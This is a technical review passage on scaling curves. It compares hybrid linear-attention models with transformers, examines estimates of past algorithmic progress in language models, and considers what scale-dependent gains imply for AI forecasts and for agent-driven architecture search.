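Kimi Linear combines three Kimi Delta Attention layers with each full-attention layer. Its developers at Moonshot AI compared it with a strong transformer that uses multi-head latent attention, a form of full attention with a compressed cache. They trained both at five sizes, from 653 million to 1.7 billion active parameters, and *Kimi Linear* gives the fitted curves as

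full attention: L = 2.3092 C^(−0.0536)

Kimi Linear: L = 2.2879 C^(−0.0527)

with C in petaflop/s-days. The paper reports a compute-equivalent gain of 1.16. By the savings formula, the two curves give 1.18 at the smallest budget and 1.14 at the largest, so the hybrid's advantage shrinks slightly with scale. If the lines stayed straight, full attention would overtake near 3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

That crossover is too unreliable to use as a forecast. The exponents differ by only 0.0009, so rounding them to four decimals can move the crossing anywhere between about 10^24 and 10^25 FLOPs. The five model sizes cover only a ninefold range of compute, and the fitted losses differ by 0.014 to 0.020 nats. Zhang and colleagues also chose the hybrid's ratio and other details at the smallest size, which could favor the hybrid at that size and make its curve look flatter.

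The speed of the finished model matters more than a saving of about 14 percent in training compute. With a million tokens of context, a version with 48 billion total parameters took 1.84 milliseconds per output token, compared with 11.48 for full attention. Most of that sixfold difference comes from serving more users at once, which the smaller cache makes possible. For a single user, it was about 2.2 times as fast.

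### Losses that hide differences in recall

Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, compared a full-attention transformer with six hybrids. Half of each hybrid's layers use full attention, alternating with layers of one other type: sliding-window attention (with a window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens), Lightning attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. The researchers trained each design at four sizes, from 15 million to 104 million parameters excluding embeddings, on 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter.

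They fitted one surface to the ordinary validation loss and another to the loss on tokens that need distant context. To find those tokens, they ran an existing 8-billion-parameter model over government reports, once with the full text and once with only a nearby chunk. They kept the tokens whose loss with the full text was below 2 nats and at least 2 nats lower than with the chunk alone.

The seven validation loss curves were nearly identical. The long-context loss curves differed widely at small token counts, where the hybrid with 2,048-token windows did much worse than the others, but they moved closer together as training continued.

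This might not show up in the ordinary loss for two reasons. The validation documents had a median length of 269 tokens, so most predictions needed no distant context. Even in the government reports, only about 78 of every 13,300 tokens met the test for needing distant context. If a model's loss on those tokens rose by 1 nat, its average loss on the reports would rise by 0.006 nats, too little to notice on a scaling curve.

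A plausible reason the hybrids converge to a similar level is that they all rely on the same kind of full-attention layer for distant text. When Qiao and colleagues limited the full-attention layers to about 2,000 tokens, the long-context loss rose sharply in every hybrid. Applying the same limit to the efficient layers barely changed it. Even Gated DeltaNet, whose state can in principle carry information from any distance, contributed little.

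The efficient layers still affect how soon the full-attention layers learn to retrieve. A 2,048-token window already contains most of what helps predict the next token, so training gives the full-attention layers little reason to use earlier tokens. A 128-token window leaves more of that information for them to retrieve. Qiao and colleagues tracked the attention heads that do the retrieving and found that they developed more slowly in the 2,048-token hybrid.

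Benchmark scores show the same difference between short and long texts. The next table covers models trained on about 100 billion tokens. In the last version of the hybrid, the full-attention layers have no position encoding, the signal attention uses to determine how far apart two tokens are.

| Total parameters | Model | Average of 19 short-text tests | RULER long-text tests, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
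| 0.22 billion | Full attention | 38.1 | 25.1 |
| 0.22 billion | Hybrid, 128-token window | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| 0.22 billion | Same, without position encoding | 37.9 | 44.8 |
| 0.66 billion | Full attention | 40.5 | 47.2 |
| 0.66 billion | Hybrid, 128-token window | 41.3 | 46.1 |
| 0.66 billion | Same, without position encoding | 41.3 | 52.9 |

At the smaller size, models with almost the same short-text score differ by up to 20 points on long texts. The ordinary hybrid is 10 points ahead of full attention on long texts at the smaller size but slightly behind at the larger size, so a ranking on long texts can depend on scale as much as a ranking on loss does.

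Position encoding also affects the result for Kimi Linear. *Kimi Linear* compares 48-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and reports an average of 54.5 on long-context tests for its hybrid and 52.2 for a full-attention transformer. The hybrid has no position encoding in its full-attention layers. With a standard encoding in those layers, it scored 51.8, slightly below the transformer. A hybrid built with Gated DeltaNet scored 51.2, although it had beaten the transformer on 8 of 14 short-text tests after pretraining. Kimi Linear's higher long-context average may come as much from the change in position encoding as from the new linear layers.

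### Which designs the set-ups favor

Three of the studies describe their training closely enough to compare their biases. The compute figures are estimates from model sizes and token counts.

| Study | Compute in the fits (FLOPs) | Passage length | Learning rate | Authors' own designs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Up to 1.5 × 10^22 | 8,192 | One value for all models | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.5 × 10^20 to 1.3 × 10^21 | 4,096 | Tuned for the transformer, then reused | Yes |
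| Qiao and colleagues | 1.4 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^19 | 16,384 | Tuned for the transformer, then reused | No |

Researchers who test their own design have a reason to tune it more carefully than the baseline, and both Poli and colleagues and Han and colleagues also tested their own. But the learning rates in these three studies favor the transformer baseline. Shen and colleagues used 0.0003 throughout, which is close to the best rate that Cerruti and colleagues found for standard attention and about a third of the best rate for linear designs. Zhang and colleagues ran a grid search for the transformer at each size and used the same settings for Kimi Linear. A badly matched learning rate can raise the loss by 0.02 nats or more, which is as much as Kimi Linear's whole lead, so its true compute-equivalent gain may be larger than 1.16.

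Qiao and colleagues weakened the recurrent layers further. To match parameter counts, they shrank the states of Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 and removed a short convolution that both designs normally include. Removing the convolution raised the validation loss of their smallest Gated DeltaNet hybrid by 0.032 nats at 100 tokens per parameter and by 0.013 at 1,000. The curves still nearly coincided, which makes it more credible that hybrids can match a transformer's loss.

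The case for equal recall at large scale is weaker. Qiao and colleagues' main fits only include models with up to 65 million parameters, and even their shortest runs used several times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter. They also trained on long passages from the start, whereas most developers begin with short passages and move to longer ones later. A hybrid trained less on long passages might finish training before its recall catches up.

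### What released models use

Many leading open models released in 2026 are hybrids, but of different kinds. According to *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, and Ring-2.5-1T has seven, the ratio Han and colleagues had chosen for their larger model. MiMo-V2-Flash instead has five sliding-window layers for each full-attention layer. *HySparse* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron models mix attention with Mamba layers, and that GPT-OSS and Gemma 3, both from 2025, use sliding windows. Some of these windows are only 128 tokens long, which fits Qiao and colleagues' finding that small windows do not hurt recall.

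These choices are good evidence that hybrids work well enough at full scale to be worth using for their lower running costs, but weaker evidence about which hybrid is best, because companies also weigh memory, hardware and the software they already have.

Some developers remove full attention altogether. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes recent models that combine linear attention with sliding windows, so their memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. Such a model lacks the layers that did nearly all the long-range retrieval in Qiao and colleagues' hybrids, so a scaling curve that matches a transformer's would be especially weak evidence that it can recall distant text.

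## Using scaling curves to measure past algorithmic progress

Researchers also use scaling curves to estimate how much training methods have improved over the years. In this literature, algorithmic progress means a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same performance. If reaching a given loss in 2023 took 1 percent of the compute it took in 2014, the gain would be 100-fold. Besides architecture, the term covers optimizers, tokenizers, the balance of parameters and tokens, and often better training data.

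### An estimate from published models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from existing models instead of training new ones. They used about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's parameter count N, training tokens D, publication date and loss on one of three standard test texts. They then added calendar time to the loss surface:

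L = A/(N·e^(gY))^α + B/(D·e^(hY))^β

Better methods have the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(gY) and the training data by e^(hY), where Y is the number of years since a reference date. The "effective" compute of a fixed budget therefore grows at a yearly rate of g + h. The formula has no irreducible loss term because the data used for the fit could not determine its value.

In Ho and colleagues' preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extended the trend from 2014 to 2023 and got a gain of about 22,000 times. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023.) The total is very sensitive to the rate. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400 and one of 7.5 months gives about 22,000, while 14.3 months gives about 190 and 4.5 months about 17 million. Ho and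 colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that nothing in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000 times.

The formula gives every model published in the same year the same multiplier, so a new method must save the same fraction of compute in a tiny model as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues made a similar assumption when they modeled the transformer's effect as a fixed percentage cut in loss. They found a cut of 4.6 percent. Because their formula allows little variation with scale, the equivalent compute gain rises only from 6.6 at 10^22 FLOPs to 7.2 at 10^25.

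Formulas with other kinds of exponents, including exponents that change over time, predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred formula, so we cannot tell from the published models whether the gains depend on scale.

A simpler method is to choose a performance level and track the least compute needed to reach it each year, but the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the level chosen. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) reports that the compute needed halved every 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and every 0.67 months at 88 percent.

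### Developers with better methods may choose different budgets

The formula also treats all developers as equally efficient in any given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers differ in efficiency and choose their budgets knowing how good their own methods are.

If developers with better methods can release leading models with less data, while weaker rivals use more data to keep up, large datasets will seem less helpful than they are because the developers using them have worse methods. The fit will then attribute too little of the improvement over the years to data and too much to calendar time, so it will overstate algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods also have the largest datasets, the fit will understate algorithmic progress.

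Whitfill simulated both cases using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, with data efficiency set to grow by 45 percent a year. The fit gave 93 percent a year when the correlation between dataset size and hidden efficiency was −0.5, and 16.5 percent when it was +0.5. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume. Nobody knows the sign of the real correlation.

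Whitfill's first guess is that the estimated rate of progress could be about nine times too high, because Ho and colleagues estimated a data exponent of about 0.04, while controlled experiments give about 0.37. If the whole rate were that far off, the nine-year gain would be about 3-fold instead of 22,000-fold.

But much of the difference between the exponents probably comes from leaving out the irreducible loss. On the loss surface fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, 1 percent more data lowers the total loss of a very large model by 0.14 percent at 1 billion tokens but by only 0.04 percent at 100 billion. A formula without an irreducible loss would therefore give a small exponent even if every developer were equally efficient. It would also shrink the estimated effect of calendar time, so the two errors would largely cancel in the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues found that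 adding an irreducible loss hardly changed their halving time. Whitfill acknowledges that the exponents could differ for many reasons.

The premise that developers differ in how efficiently they use compute is well supported. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that some developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, while progress shared by the whole field improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period. They measured performance by scores on a multiple-choice exam, which also reflect fine-tuning and training on the output of larger models, so differences in pretraining efficiency alone may be smaller.

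Epoch AI, the research group where many of the researchers on the 2024 paper worked, later accepted that the objection could be serious. It now puts the study's rate at 3-fold a year, with an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

Estimates of this kind treat algorithmic progress as whatever improvement compute does not explain, much as economists measure productivity. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show how this can go wrong. The usual assumption is that capability P equals algorithm quality Q times compute C:

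P = Q·C

Suppose the truth is instead an extreme case of scale dependence:

P = min(Q, C)·C

As long as C is smaller than Q, capability equals C², so ten times the compute gives a hundred times the capability. A researcher who assumes the first formula would divide the hundredfold improvement by the tenfold increase in compute and conclude that algorithms had become ten times better, even though they hadn't changed.

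*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, applies the same reasoning to transformers. In a hypothetical case, developers switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute. If the transformer's advantage was ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 budgets, the usual method would show a tenfold gain between those years, or about 39 percent a year.

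### Rebuilding the total from experiments

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring individual inventions. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sublayer instead of after it | 1.87 |
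| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Less than 1.05 |

The gains from the individual changes don't multiply when the changes are combined. From the separate measurements, Gundlach and colleagues expected the modern transformer to be 3.55 times as efficient as the older-style version, which reverses four of the changes at once, but their fitted curves gave only 1.33. A component may depend on the others, so removing it from a modern model can hurt performance more than its absence did in an older one. The shortfall is uncertain, however, because individual training curves gave 2.7.

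Adding the switch from LSTMs brought the measured total to a factor of 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues then used other studies' estimates for the inventions they had not tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for tokenizers. Multiplying all four gives about 76 at small scale, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

Gains that grow with compute could account for most of that gap. The next table breaks down the gains at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, a typical amount of training compute for a leading model in 2023 according to the trend Gundlach and colleagues used. The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply.

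| Step | Gain | Share of the logarithmic total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and tokens | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing to Hoffmann and colleagues' advice | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes assumed to help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two steps that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The result is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest the gap could reflect data selection, tokenizers, small inventions they did not count or an error in the exponents.

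Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from rebalancing by using the Chinchilla surface to predict the loss of a model with Kaplan and colleagues' balance, then solving for the compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. They found almost no gain at 10^19 FLOPs, a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and a factor of about 7 at 10^23. They used the coefficients that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published. With the corrected values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the gain at 1.3 × 10^22 is about 2.3, which would lower the total to about 2,100.

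The 2x gain attributed to mixture-of-experts may be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the gain grew with compute, though they disagree widely on its size. One estimated 7x at 10^22 FLOPs, and the other estimated 20x at 10^20 FLOPs. Using 7x instead of 2x would raise the total gain to about 11,800x.

### How far the curves extend

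The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOPs, so reaching 1.3 × 10^22 means extending the transformer's curve by about five orders of magnitude. According to the published coefficients, an older-style transformer with a good balance of parameters and tokens would reach a reducible loss of about 0.81 nats at that budget. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOPs to match it, which is eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. Epoch AI used the word "heroically" for a similar extrapolation in an earlier version of the paper.

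The total also depends heavily on the gap between the two exponents. It ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap by 25 percent while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. Changing the irreducible loss from 1.6 to 2.2 mattered much less. In every case, the switch to transformers and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the progress.

The rough agreement with 22,000 is therefore weak evidence for either estimate. The two totals would be equal if the gap were about 0.031 instead of 0.026, based on interpolation within the tested range. The study's total has also changed. An earlier abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930, about twice the current figure.

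### Progress depends on the reference algorithm

If gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on which old method a researcher chooses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers, identical in design but trained with more compute each year. The models' compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against dense transformers.

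With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a transformer trained with compute C, so the gain over LSTMs grows as C^0.39. A developer who increased compute 3.5-fold each year would measure about 63 percent annual progress over LSTMs without inventing a new algorithm. Between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOPs, the gain over LSTMs grows about sixfold. The gain over a transformer with Kaplan and colleagues' balance grows more slowly, and the gain over a well-balanced dense transformer does not grow.

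The comparison with LSTMs shows how much compute the old method would need to match today's models. It doesn't show how much a developer who already uses transformers has gained from recent research, which has to be measured against a recent transformer.

Holding compute fixed also changes the estimated efficiency gain. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, Forethought calculated a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 if training budgets grow as they did historically, but only 155-fold if compute stays at 10^18 FLOPs. Fixing compute lengthens the doubling time from about 7 months to about 13. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so progress among transformers was much slower.

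### Separating better models from better data

Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same web text, so their experiments could not measure gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026) also varied the data. They paired published transformer recipes, from GPT-2 (2019) to OLMo-2 (2025), with public datasets, from OpenWebText (2019) to UltraFineWeb (2025). They trained these pairs at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOPs and looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for each pair at each budget.

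Loss on one test text would favor models trained on similar text, so Patel and Han used the average score on ten sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, the newest recipe needed 3.7 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same score, and the newest dataset needed 12 times less than the oldest. The gain from better data was therefore about three times as large as the gain from better models.

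Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 3.7-fold and 12-fold gives about 44-fold, which overstates the total. The same happens when the gains from individual components of a transformer are multiplied.

Their result may seem to contradict the claim that architecture accounts for most of the progress, but the two studies measured different things.

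| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | An LSTM of a kind available in 2012 | A 2019 transformer |
| Performance measure | Loss on web text | Scores on ten sets of questions |
| Largest experiments (FLOPs) | About 10^17 | 10^19 |
| Gain from changes to the transformer | 1.33 to 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Gain from better data | 3, from other studies | 12 |

Patel and Han started after the switch from LSTMs, which in the other study accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a log scale. They also chose a good balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe, which removed any gain from rebalancing. The remaining changes are all to the transformer, and in both studies they give less than a tenfold gain in small models.

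The estimates for data differ partly because they use different performance measures. A dataset rich in educational text can teach a model to answer science questions without much lowering its loss on ordinary web pages. The choice of questions matters too. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because the questions had little to do with that material.

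The twelvefold gain from data at 10^19 FLOPs may shrink in larger models. UltraFineWeb is heavily filtered, and strict filtering helps most when a small model is trained on little text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that the best filter became looser as compute grew. The best filter kept the top 3 percent of the text at small budgets, and was forecast to keep the top 10 percent of one collection and the top 30 percent of another at 10^23 FLOPs. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concluded that when the supply of text is limited, not filtering works best given enough compute.

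Patel and Han may have underestimated the gain from better models at the same budgets. Some components mainly keep large runs stable or reduce the computation needed for long texts, and these benefits hardly appear in small models trained on passages of 2,048 tokens. Tuning is another source of error, since Patel and Han fitted learning rates for most recipes from a few trial runs but used the published settings for OLMo-2. Neither study measured improvements made after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, or tested different tokenizers.

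Nanochat, a small recent model, provides a rough check on the contribution of better data. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, but cost about $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data. The breakdown is a guess, but it is similar to Patel and Han's result for models of that size.

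### Which claims the curves support

The evidence is strongest for comparisons near the scales researchers tested. In two separate experiments, changes to the transformer produced gains in the low single digits for small models. Gundlach and colleagues also found by direct measurement that LSTMs need several times as much compute as modern transformers at small scale. The transformer's advantage probably grows with compute, but the runs that show this cover only a narrow range.

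Claims about a whole decade are much weaker. Estimates from published models depend on assumptions about scale and about differences between developers, and newer data has not settled either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produced very wide ranges of estimates and had too few suitable models to test whether progress depends on scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that published rates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Estimates from experiments avoid differences between developers but depend on extrapolating curves far beyond the data.

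Larger LSTM experiments would narrow the estimate, but only partly. Suppose researchers measured the LSTM's loss at 10^19 FLOPs and the gap between the exponents was still uncertain by 25 percent. The total for the decade would then range from roughly 1,000 to 16,000, because an LSTM that matches a 2023 transformer would still need six orders of magnitude more compute. Narrowing the range much further would require carefully tuned runs at several large compute budgets to measure the LSTM's slope more precisely.

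## What scale-dependent gains imply for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts assume that training methods become more efficient at a steady yearly rate, regardless of how much compute developers have. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this assumption fails if the largest gains appear only at high compute. Limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, would then also slow algorithmic progress. Large developers would gain more than small ones from new methods, and researchers running small experiments might miss the best ideas.

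The evidence behind this argument is narrow. Most of the reconstructed gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, and its size depends on a single difference in scaling exponents measured in very small models.

### If compute stops growing

If training budgets stayed fixed, progress measured against the LSTM would slow, but a developer who already uses transformers would lose only the benefit of larger runs. This part of the argument is mainly a reason not to extrapolate the historical rate of progress to a future with fixed compute.

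A compute limit could also slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute to test them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments used about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10 percent. This effect would exist even if LSTMs and transformers had equal scaling exponents. Nobody knows how strong it is, because attempts to estimate how well extra researchers can replace experimental compute have been inconclusive.

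In the same paper's extreme model of scale dependence, fixed compute limits capability, so even a sudden leap in algorithms would eventually stop helping. But the paper adds that researchers may have found methods that favor large scale because compute was growing. If compute stayed fixed, people or AI systems might look instead for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

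The reply is plausible, and it points to a gap in the historical evidence. Gundlach and colleagues measured less than a tenfold gain at small scale, but they tested components that modern large transformers use, so their tests would not have included a method that helped only small models. The reply is still a conjecture, and it includes no estimate of how much more efficient small runs could become.

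### Large and small developers

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms give a total gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 FLOPs, less than the 32-fold hardware gain they attribute to ten years of Moore's law. Their estimate for 2023 compute budgets is much larger, at 3,360-fold, but it relies mostly on extrapolating the difference in scaling exponents.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether developers with fixed budgets can catch up with developers whose spending grows exponentially. Four of the five also worked on the LSTM experiments. In their model, the gap in loss after t years is

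gap = A·C₀^(−α)·[m^(−αt) − f^(−αt)]

Here C₀ is the effective compute both developers start with, and A and α are the coefficient and exponent of the scaling curve. The small developer's effective compute grows by a factor of m each year through better hardware and methods. The large developer's effective compute grows by a larger factor, f, because its spending rises too. Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap widens at first and then closes.

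A larger exponent has the same effect as faster growth in effective compute. If the exponent rises from α to sα, the growth in effective compute changes from m^t to m^(st), which is still exponential. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that scale-dependent progress would not change their results.

But those results concern the long run. The invented example below uses α = 0.18 and f = 12, and gives the gap as a share of the initial reducible loss.

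| Small developer's yearly growth, m | After 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 7% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 44% | 28% | 8% |

If scale dependence cut the small developer's growth from fourfold to twofold a year, the gap would still close eventually, but after ten years it would be four times as large. A forecast for the next decade therefore needs to include scale dependence.

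Whether the large developer's lead lasts also depends on how performance is measured. Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap closes on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly. On measures without a limit, such as the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, the lead can last or keep growing.

### A direct test of scale dependence

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 benchmarks into one capability score and relates it to training compute F by

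capability = k ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The paper's central estimate, a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability, assumes that new methods raise b and leave k alone. Scale-dependent methods would raise k, so capability would improve faster at large budgets than at small ones. The proposed test is to measure how much capability rises at fixed compute, for budgets of different sizes.

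The test needs better data than researchers have. The paper estimates k at 0.168 and the yearly gain at fixed compute at about 0.3 points. If new methods raised k by 10 percent, models trained with 10^25 FLOPs would gain about 0.15 points more than models trained with 10^21, or half a year's progress. But the estimates of k for three generations of Llama models ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, with the lowest for the newest generation, and errors of that size would hide a 10 percent change.

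### Where Epoch AI and Steven Byrnes disagree

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study of published models, now thinks that better data and a few scale-dependent methods each explain much of the measured progress. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho guesses that total progress is about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes accepts the evidence for scale dependence but estimates a much lower rate. Byrnes thinks that better learning algorithms, excluding the transformer and the corrected balance of parameters and tokens, have given perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 percent a year.

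Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Ho includes better data and post-training, while Byrnes treats them separately. Ho also doubts that architecture could explain the higher rate, because that rate would imply a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3.

Differences in definitions explain only some of the disagreement. Byrnes's rough breakdown for nanochat, excluding hardware savings, gives a 100-fold gain over seven years, or 1.9-fold a year, even with better data included. That figure is for a small model with little further training, so it may understate progress in the largest systems.

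The rate matters a great deal for forecasts of AI systems that speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates that progress would accelerate without any growth in human labor or compute if

(g_A / g_R) × r × 6.5 > 1

where g_A and g_R are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency and research effort. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a combined benchmark score, and r is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on it. The factor 6.5 is the number of points gained when training compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The paper sets both growth rates at threefold a year, so r has to exceed 15 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other rates of algorithmic progress.

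| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Source of the rate | Required r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues' rate at small scale, as the paper cites it | 42% |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate | 15% |
| 10-fold | Ho's 2026 guess | 7% |

The paper estimates the actual value of r at about 9 percent, based on a self-reported productivity gain that is probably too high. That would be enough at 10-fold a year but far too little at 1.5-fold. The factor of 6.5 also rests on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as extra compute does. If they raised it only half as much at a fixed budget, every threshold in the table would double.

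Ho now considers runaway progress from software alone less likely, because compute would probably be a bottleneck. Byrnes sees the history as weak evidence that researchers quickly get close to the limits of any one approach, but expects sudden advances in a different kind of AI that needs little compute.

### Whether small experiments miss good ideas

The LSTM comparison is weak evidence that small experiments miss the best ideas. The transformer already needed six to eight times less compute at the smallest scales tested, so researchers running a small experiment would have picked the right architecture and only underestimated its advantage. Rebalancing parameters and tokens is a better example of an idea that small experiments could miss, since it gave almost no gain at 10^19 FLOPs. But Porian and colleagues later found the right balance with runs of about that size, after correcting the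 tuning and the parameter count.

The opposite error also happens. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models but not in large ones.

Poor tuning can cause both errors, and Lourie and colleagues found that small models are the hardest to tune. With 4 million parameters, only 7.9 percent of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. At those rates, a 73 percent chance of finding a good setting takes about 16 random tries at the smaller size and four at the larger. Lourie and colleagues needed 256 settings at each size to fit an accurate scaling curve, though their smallest models trained in under an hour on one GPU. A search that tries each new idea with a single setting may mostly select ideas that suit that setting.

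### Architecture research by AI systems

AI agents can now test hundreds of changes to small models, far more than a developer could afford to test on large ones. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) gave 16 agents, all running GPT-6 Astra, a budget of 80 rounds of research. The agents looked for improvements to Gated DeltaNet-2, a linear-attention design, in models with about 150 million parameters. Their best design added a vector to the usual matrix state, and this vector contributes to the output regardless of the query.

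Liu and colleagues then trained that design with 1.3 billion parameters. It beat Gated DeltaNet-2 at equal training FLOPs in language modelling, common-sense questions, and artificial and realistic retrieval tasks. The larger runs used about 58 times as much compute as the smaller ones, by the 6ND estimate. The agents had chosen the design using only small models, so the large run was a fair test of whether the improvement transferred.

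However, two sizes are too few to tell whether the advantage will keep growing, and every design used the same optimizer settings. When the agents searched only for better language modelling, their improvements also carried over less consistently to other tests.

Andrej Karpathy, who created nanochat, ran a broader search for small improvements. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), an agent tried about 700 changes to a 12-layer model in two days and kept about 20. The changes also worked in a 24-layer model, where they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That 12 percent speedup averages about 0.6 percent per change, so one or two of the 20 could be useless or slightly harmful without anyone noticing. The nanochat leaderboard's rules partly address this problem by requiring improvements to work at different depths.

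The effects of other automatically found choices reversed in larger models. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent developed an image classifier over about ten weeks. The table shows how three training choices changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Choice | 5.8 million parameters, 10 image classes | 22 million parameters, 100 image classes |
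|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Softening the target labels | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| No longer skipping layers at random | +0.46 | −0.60 |

The dataset changed along with the model, so size alone may not explain the reversals. All three choices also concern training rather than architecture. The agent kept its old settings for the larger model and rechecked them only after a person told it to.

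Rankings can also change when only the length of training differs. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), the results of 5-minute and 2-hour runs had a rank correlation of 0.54. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten pairs of designs would rank in the opposite order after the longer runs.

A search for fine-tuning data gave more stable rankings. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) retested seven data selections on a 7-billion-parameter model after a search at 1.5 billion. The rankings at the two sizes had a correlation of 0.82. The two worst selections stayed at the bottom, but the third-best fell to fifth.

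Both Karpathy and Liu and colleagues retested only changes that had succeeded in small models, so their results can't show how many good ideas the agents rejected. Retesting a random sample of the rejected ideas at a larger size would give an estimate. Researchers rarely do this because large runs take so much more compute. By Liu and colleagues' figures, training all 80 proposals at the small size would take about as much compute as one and a half runs at the large size.

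### What a forecaster can assume

If compute keeps growing, a forecaster can start from the scaling curve of a recent transformer and add a separate allowance for better methods and data. Including the transformer's growing advantage over LSTMs in that allowance would count it twice, because the curve already reflects it.

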